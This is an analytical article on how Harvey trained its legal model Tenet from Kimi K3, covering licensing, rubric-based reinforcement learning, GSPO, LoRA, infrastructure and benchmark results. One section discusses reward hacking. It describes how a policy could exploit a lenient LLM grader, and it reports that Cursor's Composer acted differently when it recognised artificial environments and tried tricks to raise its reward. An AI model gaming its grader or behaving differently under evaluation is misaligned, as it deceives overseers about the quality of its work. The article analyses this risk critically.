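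Harvey could also give the firm the weights and let it run the model. The licence allows this, and clause 2 wouldn't apply to the firm because it would not be selling access to a model. But the firm's use might not count as internal, because a memo that the model drafted for a client is an output that reaches a third party. A large firm's legal services also earn more than $20 million a month, which could trigger the naming rule. Moonshot evidently wrote that rule for apps, though, and a memo has no user interface on which to display the name.

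A firm that uses K3 through a hosting provider also has to check that provider's terms. Databricks, for example, forbids its customers to use Kimi models or their output to build anything that competes with those models, a restriction that Moonshot's licence does not contain.

Harvey's position under the licence depends on facts that are not public. Neither Harvey nor Moonshot has said whether they have a separate agreement, which could override all the terms of the standard licence. It is also unclear whether Fireworks is a certified partner, and whether its contract with Moonshot covers models that customers have trained. Moonshot worked with some hosts before the public release. Baseten's *How to build a day zero API for Kimi K3* thanks Moonshot for early access to the weights. If Fireworks also got them early, that would help explain the timing of Harvey's training.

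### Moonshot's share of the revenue

Hosting companies can less easily argue that clause 2 doesn't apply to them, since they sell access to models. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. It also warns that the US government could prohibit a contract with Moonshot more easily than a download.

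On 26 August, Reuters reported that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host K3 on their clouds, and wanted up to 30% of the revenue. The fullest retelling is *中国AI新星谈判美国AI巨头，要分30%收入* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Moonshot had offered other large customers similar terms, and had already signed revenue-sharing deals with some smaller cloud companies. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies still had to agree on how to split the money, who could access customers' data, and how to audit the number of tokens. Auditing matters because Moonshot can't see how much a host sells unless the host reports it.

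By then, Microsoft's customers could already use K3 through Fireworks on Microsoft's AI platform, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported in July. But Microsoft's *FW-Kimi-K3* warns that using this service sends customer data outside Microsoft's systems. If Microsoft hosted K3 itself, it could keep the data on its own machines, which many law firms would prefer.

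People's Daily Online's *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026) still described the talks as under way on 1 September. As of early December, there is no public sign that they have produced a deal or collapsed. Sacra treats the 30% figure as a negotiating position, and no host has published the rate it pays.

If Fireworks paid the full 30%, Moonshot would receive $4.50 of the $15 a customer pays for each million tokens of output. Such payments may explain why hosts barely undercut Moonshot. On release day, Willison found seven companies offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Harvey can move Tenet to another host if Fireworks becomes too expensive, but the new host would probably have to pay Moonshot too.

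## How Harvey trained Tenet on legal tasks

Harvey trained Tenet with reinforcement learning. The model attempted each legal task several times, another language model graded the attempts, and the training software adjusted Tenet's weights to make the better attempts more likely. Tenet practised on invented cases instead of imitating lawyers' finished memos, so what it learned depends heavily on how Harvey built those cases and what Harvey rewarded.

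### One task from start to finish

Each training task in Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* combines a partner's request of about 50 words, a file of client documents and a rubric. In an invented example, a partner writes that a client wants to end a software licence early, and asks for a memo on whether it can and what it should do next. The file contains the licence, three amendments, some invoices and several months of email. The licence allows either side to end it with 60 days' notice, but the second amendment extends this to 180. The client has already sent its notice, but to an address that the third amendment had replaced.

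The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated workspace where it can't affect anything outside. Harvey mixes important documents with marginal ones and spreads the legal issues over several files, so an agent that read only the licence would get the notice period wrong. After saving its memo, the agent ends the attempt with a "finish" tool that Harvey added for training.

Researchers call such an attempt a rollout. It consists of turns, each of which is one action by the model and the response to it. Fireworks AI reports that each rollout ran for more than 50 turns and 100,000 generated tokens. Some ran for more than 1,000 turns.

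Rubrics have about 50 criteria on average, and hundreds for the largest tasks. Each criterion covers one point, such as a fact, a citation or a recommendation, and names the document where the grader should look for it. For the licence memo, one criterion might require the 180-day period, another a citation of the second amendment, and another the advice to send a new notice to the right address.

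A junior lawyer given a 50-word request would often ask the partner follow-up questions. Harvey lists no tool that would let the agent do this, so the training rewards good guesses about what the partner wants. K3 already tends to make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous, and this setup wouldn't teach it to check first.

### Building cases without client files

Programmers can train models on huge amounts of public code, but lawyers' working files are confidential. Pereyra said that a purchase agreement may become public after a merger, but the contracts, emails and meetings behind it do not. Having lawyers write fake files by hand was impractical, because the documents a buyer inspects before a merger can include 10,000 contracts that must all be consistent with one another.

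Pereyra credits his younger brother Julio, a lawyer at Harvey, with the solution, which was to work backwards from the rubric. A lawyer first chooses a scenario and a list of problems to plant, such as a missing contract or two contracts that conflict. A language model then generates the documents around those problems. Finally, Harvey uses Mercor and a similar company, Snorkel AI, to make the contracts look realistic. Nobody has to analyse the file to write the rubric, because the lawyer already knows which problems are in it.

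Pereyra was describing Harvey's merger reviews. For Tenet, Harvey says it similarly combined generated cases with expert correction, and also used publicly available legal data and cases built by experts. It does not give the proportions.

Planting the problems makes grading easier, but a model that generates a large case file may also create contradictions that nobody intended. An agent that reports one gets no credit, because the rubric doesn't mention it, and may lose a little for writing a longer memo. Expert review should remove some of these contradictions. A model trained only on planted problems also gets little practice with the uncertainty of real files, where nobody knows in advance how many problems there are and two partners may disagree about which ones matter.

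The invented cases also don't match customers' everyday requests. Pereyra called them "somewhat future-facing", since customers don't use the product only for merger reviews. Harvey can use feedback from its own user testing to design new tasks, but it can't directly measure how much the cases differ from real requests.

### What the reward favours

Harvey turns each graded attempt into a single number, the reward. The reward combines the fraction of rubric criteria met with a count of the underlying legal issues solved, and adds a bonus if the work meets every criterion. Harvey has not published the weights, so the table uses invented ones: 0.5 for the fraction of criteria met, 0.5 for the fraction of issues solved, and a bonus of 0.2 for meeting every criterion.

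| Attempt | Criteria met (of 50) | Issues solved (of 5) | Bonus | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| B | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 30 | 5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| D | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |

Attempt C found every issue but left out many citations and details. Attempt B was more thorough but missed an issue. B would score well above C if only criteria counted, but also counting the issues found makes their scores equal. One issue may have fifteen criteria and another only three, so without the issue count, a model could score well by writing at length about the first and ignoring the second.

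The bonus makes fixing the last mistake worth much more than fixing an earlier one. With these weights, an attempt that solved all five issues and met 49 criteria would earn 0.99, and fixing the one remaining error would raise that to 1.2. Meeting any earlier criterion adds only 0.01. Harvey has good reason to reward perfection, since only perfect work counts towards the all-pass rate.

Learning would have been slow if the model had been rewarded only for perfect work. Fireworks AI's *Make Kimi K3 Yours* illustrates this with two toy tasks. In one, K3 had to combine a few numbers to reach a target and got partial credit for coming close. It was solving almost every puzzle within about ten training steps. In the other, K3 had to cross a grid without falling into a hole and got no reward unless it reached the goal. The reward there was noisier and took longer to start rising. This isn't a controlled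 comparison, since the tasks differ in other ways too, but the same thing would happen with legal work. Plain K3 completes about 11% of Harvey's held-out tasks. If that rate applied equally to every training task, all eight attempts at a task would fail about 40% of the time, leaving the software no success to learn from. The real share would be higher because some tasks are much harder than others.

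Harvey also rewards brevity in two ways. A small adjustment favours shorter documents among attempts at the same task, which discourages padding a memo with every fact that a rubric might include. Another favours attempts that use fewer tokens for equally good work, which is a likely reason why Tenet costs little more per task than plain K3.

### The judge and how a model could game it

The LLM judge that grades the attempts is Kimi K2.6, an older Moonshot model. Harvey compared several candidates with larger models and found that K2.6 offered the best combination of quality and efficiency. Cost matters because 150 training steps, with 64 attempts per step and 50 criteria per attempt, require about 480,000 pass/fail decisions. Pereyra said that a single merger review can need more than 1,000 of these decisions, which gets very expensive with the largest models.

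Small errors by the judge can have large effects on the bonus. Suppose it wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that a memo meets, and that these errors are independent. It would then give full marks to only about 36% of memos that meet all 50 of their criteria. Harvey has not published how often K2.6's grades match lawyers' grades.

The judge's random errors partly average out over thousands of attempts, but the model can learn to exploit a consistent weakness. For example, the licence memo could mention both the 60-day and the 180-day notice periods without making clear which applies, and a lenient judge might still pass the criterion. If such memos earned higher rewards, training would produce more of them. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks said, "Models love to cheat. RL is really good at encouraging cheating." Federico Cassano,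 who led research on Cursor's coding model Composer 2, said the model behaved differently when it recognised an artificial environment, and tried tricks to get a better reward.

Harvey doesn't say whether it found anything similar in Tenet. Harvey's detailed criteria should help, because checking a memo for a particular date or clause takes less judgement than rating its overall quality. But K2.6 and K3 come from the same company and may make some of the same errors about law. If so, the judge would pass mistakes that a lawyer would catch. Tenet also improved on outside tests that used other graders, so its progress probably didn't all come from learning to score well with K2.6.

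### From rewards to changes in the model

To turn rewards into changes in the weights, Harvey used group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a method from Alibaba's Qwen team. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, compare each attempt only with other attempts at the same task. The result of this comparison is called the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

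Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts in the group, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. The four rewards in the table have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.283, so attempt A gets an advantage of about +1.41, B and C get 0, and D gets about −1.41. Training makes the choices in A more likely and those in D less likely, while B and C have no effect. Harvey uses groups of eight, but the calculation is the same.

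Because attempts are compared within a group, Tenet can learn as much from a hard task as from an easy one. A memo that meets half its criteria is a good result if the other attempts met a third. But dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies tiny differences. Rewards of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79 would produce the same advantages as those in the table, even if one wrong decision by the judge caused the whole difference. Harvey therefore has near-tied groups graded again before it uses them.

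GSPO also limits how far the model can move away from the version that produced an attempt. It measures the distance with a ratio:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

The numerator is the probability that the current model would write attempt $y_i$ in response to task $x$, and the denominator is the same probability for the older version that wrote it. The attempt is $|y_i|$ tokens long, so taking the $|y_i|$-th root of the ratio gives an average change per token. Without the root, the ratio would be useless for long attempts. If the current model made each of 100,000 tokens 0.02% more likely, the probability of the whole attempt would rise almost 500-million-fold, but $s_i$ would be 1.0002.

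The training software then tries to increase this quantity:

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\Big(s_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(s_i,\, 1-\varepsilon_1,\, 1+\varepsilon_2)\, A_i\Big)$$

The "clip" function replaces any ratio outside the two limits with the nearer limit. Making a good attempt more likely therefore raises $J$ only until $s_i$ reaches the upper limit, and making a bad attempt less likely raises $J$ only until $s_i$ reaches the lower limit. Zheng and colleagues set the limits at 0.9997 and 1.0004, but Harvey hasn't published the limits it used.

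If the current model has become much more likely to produce a bad attempt, the formula doesn't limit the push against that attempt, which grows with $s_i$ and can become very large. Harvey mentions "double-sided clipping", which probably limits this case too. Harvey also ignores individual tokens whose probabilities have changed too much.

This extra filter addresses a known weakness of GSPO. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the average over a whole attempt can look normal even when a few tokens have shifted severely. Harvey's filter can remove those tokens. The paper also criticizes GSPO for discarding an entire attempt, including the usable parts, when its average falls outside the limits. That is wasteful when one attempt takes hundreds of turns, and Harvey doesn't describe a remedy.

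The benefit of the ratio itself is less clear. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GSPO with and without weighting attempts by $s_i$, keeping the limits in both versions. On mathematics problems, the learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that the limits provide most of the benefit. Harvey says its weighting made training stable and efficient, but it has published no comparison.

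GSPO also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If the agent researches a case perfectly but leaves a citation out of the memo, training may discourage the good research along with the omission. These errors average out only over many attempts, because useful steps appear more often in good work than in bad. Zheng and colleagues suggest a variant for work with many turns that can assign different advantages within one attempt, but Harvey doesn't mention using it.

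### Training about 4% of the numbers

Harvey didn't change K3's original 2.8 trillion weights. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves them frozen and trains a much smaller set of additional numbers, called an adapter. The weights are arranged in large tables, or matrices. For each matrix $W_0$, *LoRA* (2021) adds the product of two narrow ones:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Harvey chose a rank of 64, which is the width of the narrow matrices. A typical matrix in one of K3's expert networks has 3,584 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 11 million numbers. For this matrix, $B$ is 3,584 × 64 and $A$ is 64 × 3,072. Together they have about 426,000 numbers, less than 4% of the original. However, $BA$ can change the matrix in at most 64 independent directions.

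The adapter is still very large because Harvey applied it to the entire network. *GC-MoE K3* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes three such matrices in every expert, and K3 has 896 experts in each of 92 layers. Two narrow matrices for each would make about 495,000, close to the roughly 500,000 that Harvey reports. If so, the experts' part of the adapter has about 105 billion numbers and takes up about 210 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. Fireworks describes adapters as "only megabytes" in size, which can't be true of this one.

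Fireworks recommends LoRA for changing a model's behaviour, such as its tone, output format or tool use. It recommends training all the weights for broader or really new goals, such as learning a new language or many unrelated tasks at once. Harvey's tasks cover many practice areas, but they all require much the same routine of searching a file, noticing problems and writing them up. LoRA suits that routine better than it would suit teaching K3 a new country's law. Harvey attributes Tenet's improvement mainly to more detailed answers and better citations, which fits this view.

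An adapter works properly only with the model it was trained on. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* points out that Moonshot changed the attention mechanism in 24 of the 93 layers for K3.1 Pro. To move to the newer model, Harvey would have to update its software to handle those layers and train a new adapter.

### Keeping the chips busy

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the software waits for every attempt in a batch to finish before updating the model and starting the next batch. This wastes time when one attempt takes 50 turns and another takes 1,000. Harvey instead runs attempts and training at the same time. One set of machines, the servers, keeps producing attempts, while another, the trainer, uses each group of attempts for training as soon as it is complete. After every update, the servers load the new adapter without restarting.

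The drawback is that the model may change several times during a long attempt. The servers switch to new weights while they are working, so one memo can contain text from several versions of the model. The ratio $s_i$ corrects for some of this, but it becomes less reliable as the versions differ more. Harvey therefore sets a fixed limit on how outdated an attempt may be. It hasn't said how many updates the limit allows, or what happens to attempts that exceed it.

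The trainer recalculates the probability of every token that a server produced. Even with identical weights, the trainer and the server can get slightly different results, because computers round numbers at each step and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The training software could treat these differences as changes in the model.

*SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), by the open-source software group LMSYS, helps estimate the size of the effect. LMSYS also trained K3 with LoRA. Its servers stored the weights in 4 bits and its trainer in 16, and the logarithms of the probabilities they gave each token differed by about 0.002 on average. If the trainer took the server's probabilities as its starting point, that difference alone would bring $s_i$ down to about 0.998 in a long attempt, well below the 0.9997 limit that Zheng and colleagues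 used. GSPO would then ignore nearly all the bad attempts before the model had learned anything. LMSYS used a different training method with other limits, and its run remained stable. But the calculation shows why Fireworks warns that such mismatches can cause the software to discard tokens and eventually make the reward collapse.

Fireworks wrote the trainer and server software together to keep the difference small. Its servers process many requests at once, and it fixes the order of their calculations so that a request gives the same result whatever else is in the batch, a property called batch invariance. The system also passes along the exact tokens instead of plain text, since software can split the same text into tokens in more than one way.

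A rounding difference can also change which of K3's experts the router picks when the choice is close. The trainer would then use a different part of the network from the one that generated the token. Harvey avoids this with router replay, in which the server records the router's choices and the trainer reuses them.

Zheng and colleagues presented GSPO as a way to avoid replay, which takes extra memory and communication and can limit what the model learns. In their tests on a smaller model, about 10% of the chosen experts changed after each update, but training with GSPO remained stable because the method treats each attempt as a whole. Harvey used both GSPO and replay, an understandable precaution because its attempts are much longer and its trainer has to match a separate set of servers. Harvey hasn't reported whether training would have failed without replay.

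### The size of the run

Harvey's training set has about 1,750 tasks. Each update uses a group of eight attempts at each of eight tasks, or 64 attempts in all. Harvey calls 150 updates an epoch, which usually means one pass through all the training data. But 150 updates use only 1,200 groups, or 9,600 attempts. Harvey reports "more than 10,000" attempts per epoch, and eight attempts at every task would come to about 14,000. One explanation that fits all the figures is that the servers attempted every task and the trainer discarded some groups, either because they were outdated or because all eight attempts earned the same reward.

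Harvey doesn't say how many epochs it used. Fireworks mentions tens of thousands of attempts for each saved version of the model, which suggests at least two epochs.

If Harvey's roughly 150 chips ran continuously, they provided about 220,000 chip-hours over the two months. Neither company has disclosed the cost. At an illustrative $5 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $1.1 million, plus the lawyers' and outside experts' time. That would be a small expense for a company that raised $550 million in September, even if it had to repeat the training for every new base model.

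LMSYS did its own run on 64 chips in 12 hours, or less than 800 chip-hours. K3's score on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems rose from 43.3% to 76.7%. LMSYS counted any solution longer than 4,096 tokens as wrong, so K3 may have improved partly by learning to reason more briefly. Training on legal tasks takes far more computing power because each attempt is much longer. Harvey's 9,600 attempts, at 100,000 generated tokens each, come to almost a billion tokens per epoch, while the LMSYS run produced at most 16 million.

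### How two months fit into 24 days

Harvey published its results on 20 August, 24 days after Moonshot released K3's weights. Two months of training would have had to begin around 20 June, almost four weeks before Moonshot announced K3.

Other companies besides Baseten had early access to K3. On 22 July, vLLM (2026) reported that selected partners, approved by Moonshot, were testing K3 on their machines. LMSYS published the results of its training run on the day of the public release, so it must have trained the model before then. Fireworks probably had early access too, because it offered K3 for both use and training on release day, which would have been hard to do otherwise. On its product site, Fireworks AI advertises commercial agreements with the makers of open models and access to new models from the first day.

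None of this shows that Fireworks had K3 in June. It is doubtful that a final version existed then, because according to vLLM, the gap between announcement and release gives a model's maker time to settle on the final weights. Harvey could have started with an unfinished version, but it would have had to move its adapter to the final one or retrain it.

The two months may instead include work on an older model. Fireworks AI's *Matching frontier performance through training and harness engineering*, published in June, reports that the company had already trained Kimi K2.6 on examples of work on Harvey's benchmark. It describes this training as a first step with Harvey towards training a model of this size. An adapter for K2.6 wouldn't fit K3, which has a different architecture, but Harvey could have used the older model to test its tasks, reward and judge.

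A rough calculation suggests that K3's share of the work could have fit into the shorter period. If Harvey's chips generated and learned from tokens at the rate LMSYS achieved, one epoch would take about 13 days on 150 chips, and two would take just under four weeks. This estimate could be off by a factor of two or more, because Harvey's agents also had to read long case files, but its system spent less time idle. With a week or two of early access, two epochs would have been feasible.

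Harvey's wording counts against this explanation. Right after describing the adapter for K3, Harvey writes that it trained "the model" for two months. Taken literally, that requires access to K3 in June, which Harvey, Fireworks and Moonshot have not confirmed.

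## What the benchmarks show about quality and cost

Tenet completed 19.7% of the tasks in Harvey's private legal test, compared with 10.8% for plain K3. It also beat K3 on two tests that other companies designed, though on one of them the harness contributed more than the training did. Harvey ran nearly all of these tests itself, and several newer models have since scored higher than Tenet.

### How LAB grades legal work

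Anyone can download LAB's public tasks and train on them. The scores that Harvey and others publish therefore come from a hold-out set of 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private, with five from each of LAB's 24 practice areas. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) say in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* that this set has the same mix of tasks as the public one. To reduce bias, they had models from different companies grade each piece of work and averaged the results.

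*HLAB-Vals-1.1*, a ranking by the AI testing company Vals AI, lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the two judges. Tenet's training used a different judge, Kimi K2.6. If Harvey tested Tenet with the usual two judges, a trick that worked only on K2.6 would not have raised the score.

The all-pass rate is much lower than the criteria pass rate because one missed criterion fails the whole task. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which led the Vals AI ranking in November, met 96.3% of the criteria but met all the criteria in only 27.1% of the tasks. If misses occurred at random, with about 50 criteria per task, only about 15% of tasks would have none ($0.963^{50} \approx 0.15$). The actual rate is higher because misses cluster in the harder tasks.

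Small differences in thoroughness therefore become large differences in the all-pass rate. GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% of the criteria, only 1.7 points below Gemini 4 Argon, but completed 16.3% of the tasks, almost 11 points below. If Tenet fits the same pattern, it gained nine points over K3 by meeting about 1.4 points more of the criteria, less than one extra criterion per memo. LAB gives that criterion the same weight whether it is a page reference or the deadline on which the client's case depends.

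The hold-out set also included 17 criteria that no agent could meet. Harvey had removed them by November, but in August they could have made up to 17 of the 120 tasks impossible for Tenet and its competitors to complete.

### Tenet's scores against plain K3

Harvey also used four other tests of legal work:

- **LAB Contracts** covers the drafting, review and negotiation that companies' in-house lawyers do. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Extending Harvey’s Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting*, introduced its 500 tasks in June, and Harvey scores models on 50 that it holds back.
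- **APEX-Agents**, from Mercor, puts agents in simulated offices with files and messages. Harvey used only the tasks for corporate lawyers.
- **Redline Bench** comes from the law firm Crosby and the data company micro1. The agent negotiates a contract over several rounds. As Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby Starts Contract Benchmark, Launches Agent Research Group* (2026) explains, it has to decide in each round what matters, what to leave alone and how hard to push.
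- **PRBench**, from Scale AI, consists of difficult professional questions in law and finance.

Fireworks AI published the exact scores for the first four rows below, and Harvey gave the last.

| Test | Plain K3 | Tenet | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB | 10.8% | 19.7% | +8.9 |
| LAB Contracts | 9.3% | 11.3% | +2.0 |
| APEX-Agents (corporate law) | 58.8% | 74.0% | +15.2 |
| Redline Bench | 49.3% | 55.5% | +6.2 |
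| PRBench (hard questions) | 36.0% | 36.8% | +0.8 |

Scores on APEX-Agents are much higher than on LAB, partly because APEX-Agents rubrics can be very short. Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents* describes an oil-spill task with only three criteria: the maximum liability of each of two companies, and the conclusion that the two amounts are equal. An agent can still fail by getting one number wrong, but it has far fewer chances to fail than on a LAB task.

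Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the only American model that ranked above Tenet on LAB in August. It scored 20.0%, according to the technology site MarkTechPost's check of Harvey's claims, republished by gmagazine (2026). Its lead over Tenet was equivalent to less than half a task out of 120. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 67.4% on the APEX-Agents corporate law tasks, below Tenet's 74.0%.

Mercor's *Harvey LAB* reports scores from Mercor's own run of the benchmark. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored highest at 17.8%, followed by plain K3 at 14.9% and Fable 5 at 14.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.7%. K3 was therefore close to the best American models on this kind of work before Harvey trained it.

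Harvey used older tests to check whether Tenet had lost any legal knowledge. LegalBench has 162 short reasoning tasks. CUAD tests whether a model can find 41 types of clause in 510 commercial contracts, and MAUD has 92 questions about the terms of 152 merger agreements. Fireworks AI reports no significant decline on any of them.

Tenet had little room to improve on LegalBench. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* shows the top three models within 0.3 points of one another in October, at about 88.5%. Tenet's score is mainly useful as a sign that training did not harm its existing abilities. Training seems to have made its work more careful without adding much legal knowledge.

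### How much came from the harness

The 15.2-point gain on APEX-Agents comes from comparing two models in two different harnesses. Mercor tested plain K3 in Mercor's own harness, where agents reach files through a fixed set of tools. Harvey tested Tenet in a harness that let it work on the files directly with typed commands. When Harvey tested plain K3 in that same harness, K3 scored 67.5%, so the harness accounts for 8.7 points of the gain and training for the other 6.5.

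The change of harness also explains Tenet's lead over Fable 5. Harvey reports that its harness raised Fable 5's score by "7.7%". If that means percentage points, Fable 5 would have scored about 75% in Harvey's harness, slightly above Tenet. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by 4.2% in the same harness. Because the effects were mixed, Harvey compared Tenet with the scores Mercor had published for the other models. Harvey disclosed all of this, but readers who saw only the chart would conclude that Tenet had beaten Fable 5 by almost seven points.

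On LAB, Harvey ran Tenet in the standard public harness but kept the "finish" tool used in training. It took plain K3's score from Vals AI and has not published a score for Tenet without the tool. The tool does no legal work, but it can affect the score because, in the older setup, a run ended whenever the model stopped calling tools, even if it had more to do. Grupen and colleagues found that agents that checked their draft and then revised it had all-pass rates 1.5 points higher on average, so ending a run too early can lower the score.

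Later results suggest that the tool explains only a small part of the gain. For its November ranking, Vals AI retested every model with a finish tool, a reminder for models that stop without using it, and several other fixes. Harvey had also corrected the tasks by then. With all these changes, plain K3 rose from 10.8% to 12.9%, a gain of about two and a half tasks. Tenet's 19.7% is still well above that, and Tenet might have gained from the corrected tasks too.

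Redline Bench gives the clearest evidence that training helped, because Harvey used Crosby's standard harness and grading and, according to both Harvey and Fireworks AI, Tenet was not trained on the benchmark. The 6.2-point gain is close to the 6.5 points that training added on APEX-Agents.

### How much could be chance

A test with few tasks gives an uncertain score, because a slightly different selection of tasks would have given a different one. The standard error measures the typical size of this uncertainty. For a model that completes a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, it is:

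$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Tenet scored 11.3% on the 50 tasks in LAB Contracts, with a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. For plain K3, the standard error is about 4.1 points. Tenet's advantage is two points, or one task, so it could easily be luck. Harvey's claim that Tenet is the best model on this test is uncertain for the same reason. gmagazine also points out that Harvey described the two-point gain on social media as a 22% increase, which is correct but makes a difference of one task sound large.

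The scores don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks, since 9.3% of 50 is 4.65. Harvey may have run or graded each task three times, because 14 and 17 passes out of 150 would give the published percentages. Grading the same memo again reduces the judge's errors, but it doesn't make up for having only 50 tasks.

The LAB result is stronger. Tenet gained 8.9 points over K3 on the same 120 tasks, which makes the comparison more reliable because a task that is hard for one model is probably hard for the other. If Harvey and Vals AI had used separate sets of 120 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.6 points. The gain would then be just under two standard errors, which statisticians usually treat as the borderline between a real effect and chance. Harvey would need to publish the results for each task to show how much using the same tasks improves reliability.

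Scores for single practice areas are much less certain. Each area has only five hold-out tasks, so one more completed task raises a model's score by 20 points. Grupen and colleagues found that different models led in different groups of practice areas, and concluded that firms should use several models. With so few tasks, some of those leads were probably due to chance, though the advice may still be good.

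On PRBench, Harvey itself says that the difference on the 250 hard questions is not statistically significant.

### Why plain K3 scored 26.7% in another test

Artificial Analysis also tested plain K3 on LAB's private tasks, and K3 completed 26.7% of them, according to Kimi (2026), Moonshot's product site. That is 32 of 120 tasks, compared with 13 in the Vals AI test that Harvey used. The Artificial Analysis result is also higher than Tenet's score after training. Moonshot promotes the higher K3 figure, but both are real results for the same model.

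Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) explains how its setup differed from Harvey's. Artificial Analysis used its own harness, Stirrup, with simpler instructions. It replaced Harvey's special tools and scripts for producing Word and PowerPoint files with a general tool for running code. When a model filled its context window, Stirrup condensed the earlier text, whereas in Harvey's version the task failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. The test was harder in one respect, because files had to have exactly the right names.

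The gap between K3's scores of 10.8% and 26.7% is more likely to mean that K3 worked unusually well in the simple harness, or that Harvey's document tools hindered it, than that one judge was more lenient. A lenient judge could have produced the gap by passing two or three more criteria in every hundred, since a difference of 1.7 points in criteria passed went with 11 points in tasks completed in the November ranking. But such a judge should have raised other models' scores as well. Fable 5 scored 14.2% with Artificial Analysis and 14.4% with Mercor, and Opus 4.8 scored 7.5% and 9.4%, while K3 scored almost twice as high with Artificial Analysis as with Mercor.

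No one has tested Tenet in Stirrup, so its 19.7% can't be compared with K3's 26.7%. Tenet might outscore K3 there, or the gains from training in Harvey's harness might not carry over to other harnesses. Tenet's gain on Redline Bench, which used a third harness, makes the second possibility less likely. Still, the choice of test setup changed plain K3's score by almost 16 points, more than the nine-point change from two months of training.

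### What a completed task costs

Dividing the cost per task by the all-pass rate gives the cost of one completed task. For Tenet this is $5.92 / 0.197, or about $30, and for plain K3 it is $5.62 / 0.108, or about $52. The table gives the same calculation for other models, but only rows with the same tester and month are directly comparable.

| Model | Tester, 2026 | Cost per task | All-pass rate | Cost per completed task |
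|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey Tenet | Harvey, August | $5.92 | 19.7% | $30 |
| Kimi K3 | Vals AI, August | $5.62 | 10.8% | $52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Harvey, May | $50.90 | 7.1% | $717 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Artificial Analysis, July | $18.90 | 14.2% | $133 |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis, July | $1.30 | 7.5% | $17 |
| Kimi K3 | Vals AI, November | $4.14 | 12.9% | $32 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Vals AI, November | $10.55 | 27.1% | $39 |
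| GPT-6.2 Astra | Vals AI, November | $7.33 | 16.3% | $45 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Vals AI, November | $19.37 | 5.0% | $387 |

Harvey wrote on social media that Tenet cost less than a quarter as much as leading models, but didn't name the models. Tenet's cost per task fits the claim when compared with Opus 4.7's (about 12%) but not with Fable 5's (about 31%).

Closed models have since become more competitive on cost. In November, Gemini 4 Argon cost a little more per completed task than plain K3 and completed more than twice as many tasks. Muse Ember, from the same family as Muse Spark, completed 25.0% of the tasks at $0.12 per task attempted, or less than 50 cents per completed task. But it used almost 10 million tokens per task, which implies a price of little more than a cent per million tokens. That may be an introductory price or a mistake in the ranking.

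The cost per completed task excludes training compute, which may have cost roughly $1.1 million. Tenet saves about $22 per completed task compared with K3, so Harvey would recover that sum after about 50,000 completed tasks, or roughly 250,000 attempts at Tenet's success rate. Harvey has thousands of client organisations and could reach that number, but only if they used Tenet for work of this kind.

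Lawyers' time is a much larger omission. A law firm has no hidden rubric to identify complete memos, so a lawyer has to check all of them. If checking one memo cost $300 and the firm threw away every imperfect memo, a completed task would cost about $1,550 with Tenet and $2,830 with plain K3. The model's fees would be about 2% of either total. In practice, a lawyer would correct a memo that missed one point out of 50, so both figures are too high. But they show that a firm has more to gain from better work than from cheaper tokens.

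Discussing Tenet's low LAB score, Artificial Lawyer similarly argued that agents still need too much supervision to change how large law firms work. It said this would be different at success rates of around 95%.

### Who has tested Tenet

Harvey ran every test in the table of scores above. Mercor ran the only other test in Harvey's published results, using 100 legal tasks from APEX v1, an older benchmark of single pieces of professional work. Mercor didn't show Harvey the tasks, so Harvey couldn't have tuned its model or harness to them. Harvey reports only that Tenet maintained its performance on this test. This is useful evidence that training did no harm, but it doesn't confirm the gains on long agent tasks.

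Mercor also has business ties to Harvey. It supplied experts and data for Tenet's training, and Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* states that Mercor developed APEX-Agents with Harvey and the software company Box. APEX-Agents is therefore less independent than Redline Bench, though these ties don't mean that it favours Tenet.

MarkTechPost found no public data that contradicted Harvey's claims. It could confirm plain K3's APEX-Agents score but none of Tenet's scores, because Tenet was on no public ranking. That had not changed by late autumn, when Tenet was missing from both Vals AI's November ranking of 44 models and Mercor's LAB page. Outsiders can test Tenet only with Harvey's permission.

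### Newer models

Tenet ranked second on LAB in August. In Vals AI's ranking of 19 November, seven models have scores above 19.7%:

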